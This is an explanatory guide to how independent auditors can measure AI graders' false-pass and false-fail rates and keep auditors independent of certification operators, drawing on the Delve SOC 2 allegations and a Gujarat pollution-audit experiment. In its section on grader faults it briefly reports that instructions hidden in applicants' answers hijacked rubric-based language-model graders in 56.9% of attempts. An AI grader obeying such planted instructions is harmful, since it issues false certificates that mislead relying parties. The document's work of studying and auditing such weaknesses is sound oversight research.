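# How independent auditors can check AI graders and automated certification

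## What automated certification is and what an audit of it has to show

In automated certification, software decides whether a person, product, organisation or AI model meets a stated standard. The operator runs the software and issues certificates based on its decisions, and the applicant is whoever seeks a certificate. The software is often an AI grader, a trained model that scores an applicant's work or evidence against the standard. A relying party is anyone, such as an employer, buyer or regulator, who acts on the certificate without seeing the evidence behind it. A scheme can still be automated when a person signs at the end, if the signature only confirms the software's decision.

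There are three kinds of automated certification scheme, and the most familiar is exams for people. For example, TryHackMe, which teaches cyber security, certifies people partly on written reports. A language model marks these reports almost instantly, as Strzelec and Boldura explain in *Inside TryHackMe’s AI-Powered Certification Grading System*.

Automation is also used in certifying organisations' security. A firm that sells software to other firms usually has to show that it protects their data. In the United States, a common proof is a SOC 2 report, which only licensed accounting firms can issue, according to Mondaq. Compliance software gathers evidence for these reports before a person signs them. FedRAMP 20x, the US government's newer route for approving cloud services, relies more openly on automated checks.

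The newest kind of automated certification is safety grading for AI models, where one model judges another. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chat models this way. HealthBench uses a similar method but doesn't issue a certificate. In it, a language model checks AI answers to health questions against criteria from physicians. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of automated grading, reports that on 34 of those criteria the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

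### From standard to relying party

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual certification sequence. Someone states the requirements, someone gathers evidence, someone decides whether the applicant has met the requirements, and a body attests that it has. Later checks, called surveillance, keep the attestation valid. Automation splits the decision into two steps. A grader produces a score, which is then compared with a pass mark to give a yes or a no. The process then runs from the standard to the evidence, the grader, the pass mark, the certificate and the party relying on it, and it can fail at any of these stages.

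The standard may leave out what matters. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers only the cord and not the heating element, so it cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe. Even a perfectly accurate grader would pass a pot with a dangerous heating element if its cord met the standard.

A grader can apply its rules correctly to forged evidence, so no test of the grader would detect the forgery. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's accusation that Delve, a compliance-software start-up, fabricated security evidence and steered customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the results. Delve denies this, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

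The grader may misapply the standard, and even a small scoring error can then change whether a candidate passes. Strzelec and Boldura ran TryHackMe's grader 50 times on one report summary, and it gave 12 points 36 times, 13 points once and 14 points 13 times. If the pass mark for that item had been 13, the same text would have failed 36 times and passed 14 times. A real exam adds up scores from many items, which reduces the effect of this variation. TryHackMe also manually reviews results close to the pass mark, but other operators may not.

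A certificate can cover more than the operator tested, or stay in force after what it describes has changed. People who rely on it can also take it to mean more than it does. BSI, the British standards and certification company, warns clients to check whether a certifier's accreditation (roughly, formal recognition that the certifier is competent) covers the activity in question.

### How an AI grader reaches a score

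The older design is the scoring engine. Developers collect essays that people have already scored, and software measures features of each essay such as grammar, word use, style and organisation. A statistical procedure finds the feature weights that best reproduce the human scores, and the engine applies those weights to new essays. The *e-rater® Scoring Engine* page from ETS, the US testing company that built one of the best-known engines, states that the engine "doesn’t have the ability to read". It uses features that usually accompany good writing to predict the score a human would have given, so an essay could have those features and score well even if it makes no sense. ETS uses the engine alongside human raters in its high-stakes tests, the GRE and TOEFL.

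A language model works from instructions instead. The operator sends it the task, the applicant's answer and a rubric, which lists the criteria and the points or levels for each. The model returns a verdict or a number for each criterion, and ordinary code can add up the points and compare the total with the pass mark. TryHackMe writes a separate prompt for every graded item, includes examples of reports at different levels, and adjusts the settings that control randomness. Much of the appeal is that an operator can set this up without the large stock of human-scored answers that a scoring engine needs.

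An AI grader's agreement with human graders depends heavily on what its prompt contains. In one study of German law exams that Nagl reviews, adding both the sample solution and the grading scheme to GPT-5's prompt raised its agreement with human graders from .31 to .60 in criminal law and from .58 to .91 in public law. (The measure corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.) But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so an operator cannot assume that a prompt change that helps one model will also help its successor.

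Language models also have faults that don't come from the rubric. Researchers at the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab catalogued 12 kinds of bias in models that act as judges, including a tendency to score short answers below long ones of equal quality. Applicants can also attack the grader. Nagl cites work in which instructions hidden inside an answer succeeded in 56.9% of attempts, on average, across graders that used rubrics. The most awkward fault for certification may be severity, or how harshly a model grades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay graders and found two models that tracked human scores equally well but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Both would rank students sensibly, but with a fixed pass mark they could certify very different numbers of people.

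Operators accept these risks because human grading is slow and varies more than most applicants suspect. Nagl describes a mock exam in Germany in which 15 or 16 graders each marked the same 15 scripts. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. Strzelec and Boldura give consistency, speed and scale as their reasons for automating. Saving money is another reason. A spokesperson for the Texas school-testing agency told The Austin Chronicle that hiring fewer human graders had saved about $9.8 million net.

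The critics' fear follows from the same property that operators advertise. A harsh automated grader harms everyone it marks, not just the candidates assigned to one examiner. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports a grader that marked good-faith student work far too low, a fault that testing with a single prompt did not reveal, and treats human oversight of consequential grades as a requirement. Averaging several runs of the grader does not fix the problem, since *LLM Judges as Raters* found that repetition made scores more stable but no more accurate.

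One compromise is to automate only the easy cases. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) proposes prompting the model to rate its confidence in each grade, accepting the high-confidence grades and passing the rest to people. Nagl objects that the damaging errors are wrong grades given with high confidence, which a confidence filter would accept.

### Counting the errors

To say that a grader is wrong, an auditor needs something to compare it with. That is the reference grade, the grade that an agreed expert procedure gives to a case. A false pass is then a case that should fail by its reference grade and that the grader passes. A false fail is the opposite. Three rates follow from these:

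- The false-pass rate is the share of cases that should fail which the grader passes.
- The false-fail rate is the share of cases that should pass which the grader fails.
- The wrong-certificate share is the share of issued certificates that the operator should not have issued.

They are easy to confuse with one another, and even easier to confuse with agreement, the figure operators publish most often. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 900 deserve to pass. Grader A passes everyone. Grader B fails 80 of the 100 unfit applicants and 80 of the 900 fit ones.

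| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reference grades | 90% | 90% |
| False-pass rate | 100% (100 of 100) | 20% (20 of 100) |
| False-fail rate | 0% (0 of 900) | 8.9% (80 of 900) |
| Wrong-certificate share | 10% (100 of 1,000) | 2.4% (20 of 840) |

Grader A agrees with the experts 90% of the time but fails none of the people the experts would fail. An operator could get the same agreement rate by passing everyone.

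The wrong-certificate share is the number a relying party most wants, and it depends on who applies as well as on the grader. If only half of the 1,000 applicants deserved to pass, Grader B, with no change to its software, would pass 100 unfit people and about 456 fit ones. Roughly 18% of its certificates would then be wrong, up from 2.4%. A scheme's certificates can therefore become less reliable as more weak applicants apply, even if its grader performs as well as before.

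Published figures sometimes allow the same calculation. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a language-model judge with human raters on answers to legal questions and found that they agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge passed 0.9% that the humans marked incorrect and failed 10.8% that they marked correct. Since the humans marked 28% of the answers incorrect, the judge passed about 3% of the incorrect answers (the false-pass rate) and failed about 15% of the correct ones (the false-fail rate). About 1.4% of its passes were wrong. Although this judge has lower agreement than Grader A, it would be a far safer basis for a certificate. It would also be hard on applicants, because it tended to fail correct answers that lacked detail.

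An auditor cannot do this calculation from TryHackMe's figures, because they include no false-pass rate. Strzelec and Boldura reported in May 2025 that the grader gave the same input the same score in 72% of cases and agreed with humans to within two to four points about 94% of the time. A four-point difference would not change the result for a candidate well clear of the pass mark, but it could for a candidate right at it.

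A false fail harms the applicant, while a false pass harms the party relying on the certificate, who usually learns of it late, if ever, because the applicant who received it has no reason to complain. A single accuracy figure cannot serve both parties. How to trade one error against the other depends on the stakes, and should be decided differently for hospital software than for a hobby badge.

### Trust given and trust deserved

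Surveys, hiring decisions and the contracts buyers sign show how much people trust a certificate. Whether the certification system deserves that trust depends on its error rates, the controls around it and how the certificate is used. Trust is warranted when people trust the system because it is reliable enough for that use, and would stop trusting it if it were not.

Trust in automated certification can be misplaced, and so can distrust. IANS Research notes that if the accusations against Delve are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on attestations that reflect no real testing. In the German mock exam, human markers varied in the marks they gave, so an applicant who insists on a human marker may be leaving more to luck than they realise. That variation does not by itself show that any machine does better.

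A confident explanation beside each grade, or an official-looking badge, tends to make people trust a system more without making it more trustworthy. A human reviewer can have the same effect, since a reviewer who approves whatever the system proposes does very little checking. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), guidance from the British and German accreditation bodies UKAS and DAkkS, warns certifiers of this automation bias, the tendency of people to over-rely on a system's output. An audit is useful to the extent that it gives relying parties a reason to change how much they trust the system, and it must be able to lower that trust as well as raise it.

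How much trust a grader warrants also depends on its use. Nagl judges that current evidence supports using language-model graders with rubrics for practice feedback and benchmarks. For exams that count for credit, he would have them assist examiners rather than replace them.

### Auditing the applicant and auditing the grader

In certification, an "auditor" usually examines the applicant. For example, the accounting firm behind a SOC 2 report examines one company's controls and gives an opinion on that company. An auditor of the grader instead examines the operator's system across many applicants, and reports its error rates along with evidence about how certificates are issued.

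Neither audit can replace the other. If 2.4% of a scheme's certificates are wrong, as with Grader B, a careful re-examination of one random certificate-holder will find nothing wrong more than 97 times in 100, so a clean result is no evidence that the grader works. A good audit of the grader, meanwhile, cannot identify which 20 of the 840 certificate-holders did not deserve their certificates.

A certificate for an organisation's AI management system covers how the organisation governs its AI. Certifiers assess this under the standard ISO/IEC 42001, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. An operator could legitimately hold this certificate even if its grader passes half of the unfit applicants.

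An audit of the grader should answer the two questions that NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, puts first for any audit of an AI system. These are whether the system is fit for its purpose in the setting where people use it, and whether its processes, controls and performance match the operator's claims. For a grader, that means measuring how often it passes unfit applicants or fails fit ones, checking whether it makes more errors on particular groups, and confirming that the grader under test is the one issuing real certificates. The audit should also examine the steps before and after the grader, since a low error rate on genuine evidence is worth little if forged evidence gets in.

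Accreditation bodies have the most direct power over certifiers, so they are best placed to insist on such an audit. UKAS describes its role as to "check the checkers", meaning certifiers, by assessing their competence, consistency and integrity. Under the guidance it wrote with DAkkS, an accredited certifier has to notify its accreditor when it starts using AI and describe the system, where it is used and how far the certifier relies on it. Current accreditation rules do not let the certifier delegate the final decision to the AI, so on paper they rule out full automation. These rules do not apply to a certifier that belongs to no accreditation scheme.

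Standards bodies write requirements and leave accreditors to enforce them. According to *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, a webinar page from the US accreditation body ANAB, the revised standard for certifying persons contains new requirements for the use and oversight of AI.

Regulators can go further, because they can attach conditions to recognition. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US Federal Communications Commission requires the private certifiers that approve radio equipment to retest samples of products they have certified, taken from the supplier or the market, and report the results every year. A regulator could in principle require the same kind of retesting for a grader's past decisions. According to Nagl, the European Union classifies AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, its providers must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and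 logging, and those who use it must assign competent people to oversee it.

Buyers' only leverage is their contracts, but that can be enough. UKAS's *Certification Body Accreditation* page says that public and private organisations increasingly specify accredited certification when they buy. That requirement alone would not tell them how often a grader is wrong, because the guidance from UKAS and DAkkS calls for certifiers to validate AI that they use in evaluation but sets no maximum false-pass rate and does not oblige anyone to publish the actual rate. A buyer who wants that figure from someone other than the operator can require it in the contract.

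## Choosing an auditor who is independent of the grader's operator

If a buyer's contract requires only that someone other than the operator measure the grader's error rates, the operator will choose and pay the auditor. The auditor then has a client who wants favorable results and can hire a different auditor next year.

An operator that chooses its own auditor can bias the result even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose five auditors would measure the same grader in good faith but treat borderline cases differently, so that their false-pass rates would range from 8% to 20%. If the operator asks all five about their methods and hires the most forgiving one, that auditor will sincerely report 8%, and the relying party won't hear about the other four.

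Most of the evidence on auditor independence comes from older kinds of inspection, which *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed for lessons about auditing algorithms. Motorists who may choose their own inspector favour lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions station that has given them a bad result. Stations with more side services to sell pass more cars that break the emissions standard. Across nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. However, one study in the review found that the prospect of selling other services could lower the quality of ordinary company audits but made no difference to independent expert reports for takeover targets.

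Raji and colleagues conclude that some "third-party" audits may hardly differ from a company auditing itself. In these audits, the company picks and pays the auditor and sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and little happens afterwards. Many of the audits an operator could buy today and call independent fit this description.

### The Delve affair

The accusations against Delve, discussed earlier as a case of possibly forged evidence, also concern who brings in the auditor. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Delve's two founders left MIT in 2023 to build the company, which was soon valued at $300 million.

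In late December 2025 someone emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Staff at several of those customers compared notes. On 19 March 2026 one of them published the results under a pseudonym in *Delve*, which alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that willing audit firms signed them (DeepDelver, 2026).

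DeepDelver searched 494 leaked SOC 2 reports for a stock sentence about endpoint security and found it in 493, which became the most widely repeated figure. Press accounts turned this into 493 nearly identical reports, a stronger claim than a text search for a few sentences can support. The sentence also comes from the part of the report in which a company describes its own systems. Companies often start that part from a template, and a real audit could still have followed. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates.

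Templates explain the rest of the material less well. The leak included 259 Type II reports, in which an auditor tests whether security controls worked over a period of time. DeepDelver found the same test procedures and conclusions in all 259. In every one, the auditor could not test the same four controls, because the client had supposedly had no security incident, no significant change of staff, no cyber incident that affected its insurance and no departing customer. One of the repeated sentences was missing the same word each time. It would be odd, though possible, for all 259 companies to have had none of these events during the period tested.

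The most damaging allegation is DeepDelver's report that some drafts contained the test results and the auditor's final verdict before the customer had supplied a signature, a company description or a network diagram. An auditor cannot have examined a system that nobody has described to them. The drafts alone cannot show what an auditor did between receiving and signing them, but DeepDelver alleges that the firms signed the template without changing it.

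Delve denies all of this. Its chief executive wrote to customers that the claims were false, that their reports were valid, and that human error had exposed an internal document. Infinity Compliance (2026) reproduces a later statement in which the company wrote, "We have never signed an audit report". If that is true, the question is why the independent auditors would sign.

DeepDelver offers a possible answer, though it is again only alleged. Over six months, more than 99% of Delve's clients went through one of two audit firms. Sales staff told DeepDelver's company that no Delve client had ever failed an audit. They quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 package, but when the customer mentioned a competitor, they cut the price to $6,000 and included a second certification and a penetration test. An audit firm in that position depends on the software company for nearly all its work of this kind, and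 it would know what the software company had promised.

Delve's chief executive acknowledged in his email that a document with links to draft audit reports had become public. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the company had "parted ways" with Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed it. Inc. names three customers that announced they were moving to rival platforms. None of this establishes that any signed report was false. Chio (2026) wrote in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* on 21 May that the allegations remained unproven. As the head of a company that sells vendor-risk software, he had little reason to play them down.

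### How the accounting profession responded

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for SOC 2 work. In a notice on its ethics page, the AICPA said it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name. It promised action against members who had broken professional standards or had not enrolled in peer review, and said it refers unlicensed firms to state regulators.

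The profession had seen the commercial pressure coming. A month before DeepDelver published, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘Fast and Easy’ Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026) carried a warning that accountants put their independence in question if they accept unrealistic deadlines, or take referrals from a platform that promises clients a good result. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026), from April, went through the contracts between auditors and software companies in more detail. Among the terms it treats as threats are:

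- the software company supplying a large share of the auditor's clients
- the software company selling the audit as part of a package and setting the fee
- a right for the software company to sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client
- a charge to the auditor for access to the evidence
- a "non-disparagement" clause that stops the auditor telling the client about problems.

Anyone hiring an auditor for an AI grader could ask to see the auditor's contracts and look for the same terms. A company that supplies the underlying model or the exam platform could have as much influence over the auditor as the operator does, if it sends the auditor business.

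Accounting also checks its auditors through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect a selection of its engagements. California requires this every three years for licence renewal, according to the California Peer Review Oversight Committee's *2025 Annual Report*. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) reports that, after the allegations, the AICPA told reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. If timelines look unreasonably short or other warning signs appear, the reviewer may examine several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably class the work as "nonconforming", and the firm may face further checks. From 1 June 2026,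 AICPA staff planned to contact review teams early whenever a firm with SOC 2 work came up for review.

Comparing reports is useful because each of Delve's customers saw only its own, and could not have known from reading it that hundreds of others had received the same sentences. Someone choosing an auditor for a grader can easily make the same kind of comparison by asking for three or four of the auditor's earlier reports, with names removed, and checking whether the tests and findings vary from one client to the next.

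Critics who sell competing products think the profession is too lenient with audit firms. Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) complains that firms have repeatedly been reported for meaningless reports and that none has faced meaningful discipline. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports for some time before its first peer review. Both companies gain if buyers lose faith in SOC 2, but the gap Lema describes follows from the review timetable. Peer reviews also run on a three-year cycle, which is slow for a market where sellers promise compliance in days.

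SOC 2 already had licensed auditors, a written independence rule and peer review. If the allegations are true, these safeguards did not stop a software company from writing its customers' audits. The next question is whether changing who appoints and pays the auditor works better than telling auditors to be independent.

### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on that question comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, the plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured emissions and reported to the state regulator.

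Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took 473 plants and assigned 233 of them at random to a new system, while the other 240 carried on as before. For plants in the new system:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, so that the plant had no say over the money.
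- Independent engineers went back to a random selection of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how well the reported readings matched the back-checks.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors the plants had chosen reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did. At least 52 of every 59 violating plants therefore received a passing reading, which for a grader would be a false-pass rate of at least 88%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit.

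Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. This is a modest but useful drop relative to how widely emissions vary from plant to plant, and most of it came from the plants that had polluted the most. The improvement in reporting also held when the researchers compared audits by the same auditor under the two systems, which suggests that the arrangement, not the character of the auditors, accounted for most of the improvement. Gujarat's regulator later wrote random assignment into its own rules.

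The experiment does not show which change produced the effect. Raji and colleagues cite it as evidence about payment, but the plants in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Back-checks alone might have achieved most of the effect, or they might have achieved little while plants could still fire a strict auditor. A commissioner who copies only the central payment is assuming that it works on its own, which nobody has shown.

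### What carries over to AI graders

A grader's operator wants a low published false-pass rate for much the same reason that a factory wants a low particulate reading, and an auditor who needs next year's contract knows this. If a regulator or a large buyer ever sets a maximum false-pass rate of, say, 5%, and operator-paid audits keep finding 4.8%, the bunching of readings just below the limit in Gujarat is a good reason to have someone else repeat a few of the audits.

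Back-checks should be easier for AI graders than for factory emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so a different reading a week later doesn't show that the first auditor lied. With a grader, a second auditor can run the same cases through the same version and should get nearly the same figures, allowing for any randomness in the grader. This depends on the operator keeping the old version available and on both auditors having enough access to it, which the contract can require.

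Other parts carry over less well. A particulate limit is a number set in law, and a calibrated instrument can measure emissions against it, but a grader's false-pass rate depends on reference grades, which experts disagree about. An auditor who wants to please the operator could get a flattering result without inventing any data, by choosing a lenient panel of experts or leaving out the kinds of case that the grader handles badly. A back-check that reused the same panel and cases would confirm that result. A back-check of a grader audit therefore has to include some new cases with reference grades from different experts.

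Assigning auditors at random is less effective when few are qualified. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors who could measure smoke. A scheme that certifies radiology software, for instance, may have only a handful of auditors who understand both the medicine and the models, and most of them may have worked for one of the companies involved. Drawing at random from a pool of three does little to protect independence, since each auditor will audit the same operator again within a few years.

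The plants cleaned up because the audits went to a regulator that could punish them. Many grader operators have no such regulator. An honest audit would still inform buyers, but whether the grader improves would depend on what buyers do with the results.

### Who appoints, who pays, who publishes, who checks

Whoever commissions an audit has some choice about each of these, even without a law. Appointment probably matters most. Ideally, an accreditation body or regulator assigns the auditor. If neither will, a large buyer can choose one, or several buyers can agree on one. If the operator insists on having a say, it can strike a name or two from a list of qualified auditors, and the auditor can be drawn at random from the rest. The operator should not be able to interview auditors about their likely findings and then choose among them.

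The operator can fund an audit without controlling the auditor's payment. Suppose a scheme issues 10,000 certificates a year and a thorough audit costs $100,000. A levy of $10 per certificate, paid into a fund that the accreditor controls, would cover the audit, and the operator could not withhold the money from an auditor it dislikes. The fee should be the same whatever the auditor finds. The auditor should also agree not to sell the operator any other services, because the hope of consulting work can influence an audit even if the audit fee is fixed.

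Companies have already restricted what AI audits cover and who can read them. Raji and colleagues describe two sellers of hiring software that volunteered for outside audits. Pymetrics helped its auditors decide which questions to ask, in what they called a "cooperative audit". HireVue set the scope of its audit, had its own publicity staff handle announcements about the results, and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report. Such an audit can be competent and still be of little use to a relying party, who sees only what the company wants to show. A fairer term would give the operator a fixed time, say 20 working days, to correct factual errors and ask the auditor to remove real secrets. The auditor would then publish the report with or without the operator's approval.

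Someone must also be able to check whether the auditor did the work. In Raji and colleagues' survey, every scheme that let companies choose and pay their own third-party auditors also required those auditors to be accredited. Accreditation is a useful minimum, but it shows only that an auditor was competent when last assessed, and the licensed firms in the Delve affair had that kind of standing or claimed to. Inspecting finished audits gives stronger evidence. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor also earned consulting fees from it, the United States created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found auditors subject to the board's inspections did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, most of them abroad. They suggest a similar board for audits of algorithms.

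Repeating even a small share of audits can catch an auditor who routinely invents results. Suppose an auditor invents the results of all 20 audits they carry out in a year. If a second auditor repeats a random 10% of audits, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 is repeated. An auditor who invents a single result has only a 10% chance of having that audit repeated. Random repeats are therefore much better at catching routine fabrication than an occasional favour to a client. To catch occasional favours, an accreditor would do better to choose which audits to repeat, starting with those that finished suspiciously fast or found suspiciously little.

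A relying party who arrives after these decisions have been made can still ask about them. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* lists questions for companies that receive a SOC 2 report, including who performed the audit and whether the auditor had an evident conflict of interest. The same questions apply to an audit of a grader, and if the operator can't answer them, the relying party has reason to doubt the auditor's independence.

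### What the law requires

New York City has the best-known law of this kind. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. Raji and colleagues criticised the proposal for leaving unclear how auditors would be selected or vetted. The city's later rules partly address this by excluding anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. But the employer or the vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

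The New York law requires the auditor to test the tool that scores candidates, but only to compare its results across groups. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median. Each group's rate is then divided by the highest group's rate. Grader A from the earlier example, which passed everyone who applied, would get a perfect ratio of 1 for every group. The law doesn't require the auditor to check whether the people the tool selects can do the job, and it sets no minimum ratio. It probably wouldn't cover a certification exam that a candidate took elsewhere and merely listed on an application.

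Enforcement has been weak. According to a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right place. Complaints would likely be rare even if the helpline worked well, because rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them, let alone that the employer had to publish an audit.

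California legislators have tried to regulate AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any audit that state law requires, and would give the public a way to report misconduct by an auditor. The bill would not require anyone to audit a grader, so it would matter for automated certification only if another statute required such an audit.

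SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. These bodies would examine the model being certified. If a body used another model to do the grading, the bill's safeguard would be the Attorney General's power to approve the body's plans and withdraw its designation. That oversight could catch a careless certifier, but it is no substitute for measuring how often the grader passes a dangerous model. Because of the legal defence, a false pass could also weaken an injured person's claim.

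Raji and colleagues note that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, similarly counted auditors as independent even though the platform under audit would choose and pay them. For now, anyone commissioning an audit who wants the Gujarat protections will usually have to write them into the contract.

### The cost of strict independence

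Many people who build or audit AI graders would object, with some reason, that strict independence rules make auditors scarce and audits slow. The people who best understand a grader are often those who built it or advised its operator. If the rules exclude everyone who has ever taken money from the industry, the remaining auditors may be few and not very good. An operator who waits nine months for an approved auditor may have replaced the grader twice before the audit begins.

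Independence does not guarantee competence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition software for years and had no commercial stake in it. Yet Raji and colleagues count this testing as an audit failure, because the institute did not measure differences between demographic groups until outside researchers had shown that these differences were large. It then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. An auditor with a conflict of interest but a better list of questions might have found the problem sooner, though the client might not have allowed them to publish it.

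Compulsory rotation requires an auditor to give up a client after some years. The new auditor brings a fresh look, but lacks the previous auditor's years of knowledge about the client's systems and may need months to understand where the data comes from. One study of accounting found more corrections to past financial statements in the two years after a change of lead partner, but few other benefits. Raji and colleagues call the evidence on rotation mixed and the evidence on selection and payment strong.

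That difference suggests being strict about keeping the operator out of choosing the auditor and deciding whether to publish, since this excludes hardly any experts. An auditor who once worked in the industry can still be on the list if the past job is disclosed and was not with this operator or its model supplier, and if someone other than the operator makes the draw. The operator's engineers can explain the system to the auditor without deciding what the auditor tests. Rotation can wait until there are enough auditors.

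Audits also don't all need to meet the same standard. Raji and colleagues point out that inspectors with limited resources often go where the risk or the complaints are greatest. An accreditor could let low-stakes schemes choose their own auditors, back-check a few of them each year, and save assigned auditors for graders whose false passes could injure someone. The hobby badge would get a quick and somewhat conflicted audit, which seems acceptable. For hospital software, the people relying on the certificate would probably accept a delay of some months to get an assigned auditor.

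## Defining the claim and tracing how a certificate is produced

An auditor can check a claim only if evidence could show it to be false, and the wording on a certificate is often too vague for that. Suppose a scheme certifies home-care workers as "competent to give medicines". Each year 10,000 workers write answers to case questions, a language model scores them out of 100, and anyone who gets 70 or more receives a certificate. Nobody can measure whether the certificates are correct until someone defines "competent" and decides which workers the claim covers.

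A testable form of the claim would be that in 2027, version 2.4 of the grader, with a pass mark of 70, passed no more than 5% of the candidates who should have failed under version 3 of the standard, and failed no more than 10% of those who should have passed.

The standard needs a version number because the experts who set the reference grades must work from the same text as the grader. The claim must also specify which candidates it covers, because a grader that does well on fluent typed answers may do badly on answers dictated in a second language.

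The version of the grader includes the model, the prompt, the settings and the code that adds up the points, since a change to any of these can change who passes. If staff review every score from 67 to 73, the claim should also state whether the error rates describe the grader alone or the grader and staff together. Care agencies that hire these workers need the combined error rates, but the grader's own error rates show how much the scheme depends on its staff.

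### How many errors are tolerable

The 5% and 10% in that claim should come from the harm that errors do. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 candidates should fail. The agencies estimate that each unfit worker with a certificate costs $8,000 on average in retraining, supervision and compensation for mistakes. A fit worker who wrongly fails loses about $400 in retake fees and delayed pay. One false pass is then as costly as 20 false fails, and the operator can compare pass marks:

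| Pass mark | False passes | False fails | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 160 (8%) | 300 (3.75%) | $1.40 million |
| 70 | 100 (5%) | 800 (10%) | $1.12 million |
| 75 | 80 (4%) | 1,700 (21.25%) | $1.32 million |

Of these three, 70 does the least harm. It may still be intolerable, because human examiners might do better at a price the agencies would pay. The sum also doesn't show who is harmed, so a large enough saving for the agencies could outweigh the harm of failing thousands of competent people. A separate limit on each error rate prevents this.

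Some people will refuse to put a price on a patient's injury. They can instead start from the number of unfit workers that supervisors could realistically catch before anyone is hurt. If that number is 100 a year, the ceiling is again 5%.

The wrong-certificate share is 1.4% at a pass mark of 70. As with Grader B, it would rise if weaker candidates started to apply, so the agencies could add a ceiling of 2% on that too. All the ceilings have to be in writing before the auditor has any results, or the operator will be tempted to call whatever the grader achieves tolerable.

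### What each level of access reveals

An auditor may get anything from a published summary to the operator's source code.

| Access | What the auditor can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Whether the figures add up and include both error rates | Which cases the operator left out and how it set the reference grades |
| Queries to the grader | Error rates on the auditor's own cases, and whether the same answer gets the same score twice | Whether real candidates get the same version and settings |
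| Logs of past decisions | Missing cases, staff overrides and odd clusters of scores just above the pass mark | Whether the decisions were right, until experts grade the cases again |
| Prompts and code | Faulty rules, such as one that counts a missing score as a pass | How often a fault affects real candidates |
| Change records | When the operator changed the model, prompt or pass mark | Changes that nobody recorded |

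Queries and logs are most useful together. The auditor can send 200 logged answers back through the test connection and compare the new scores with the old ones. If the scores differ by more than the grader's usual variation, either the test connection doesn't lead to the live grader or the operator has changed the grader since the answers were logged.

A leaked prompt would help candidates cheat, so the auditor can read the prompts on the operator's own machines. Logs contain personal data, so the auditor can work from versions without names. These are fair reasons for operators to be careful about access, but they don't justify refusing it.

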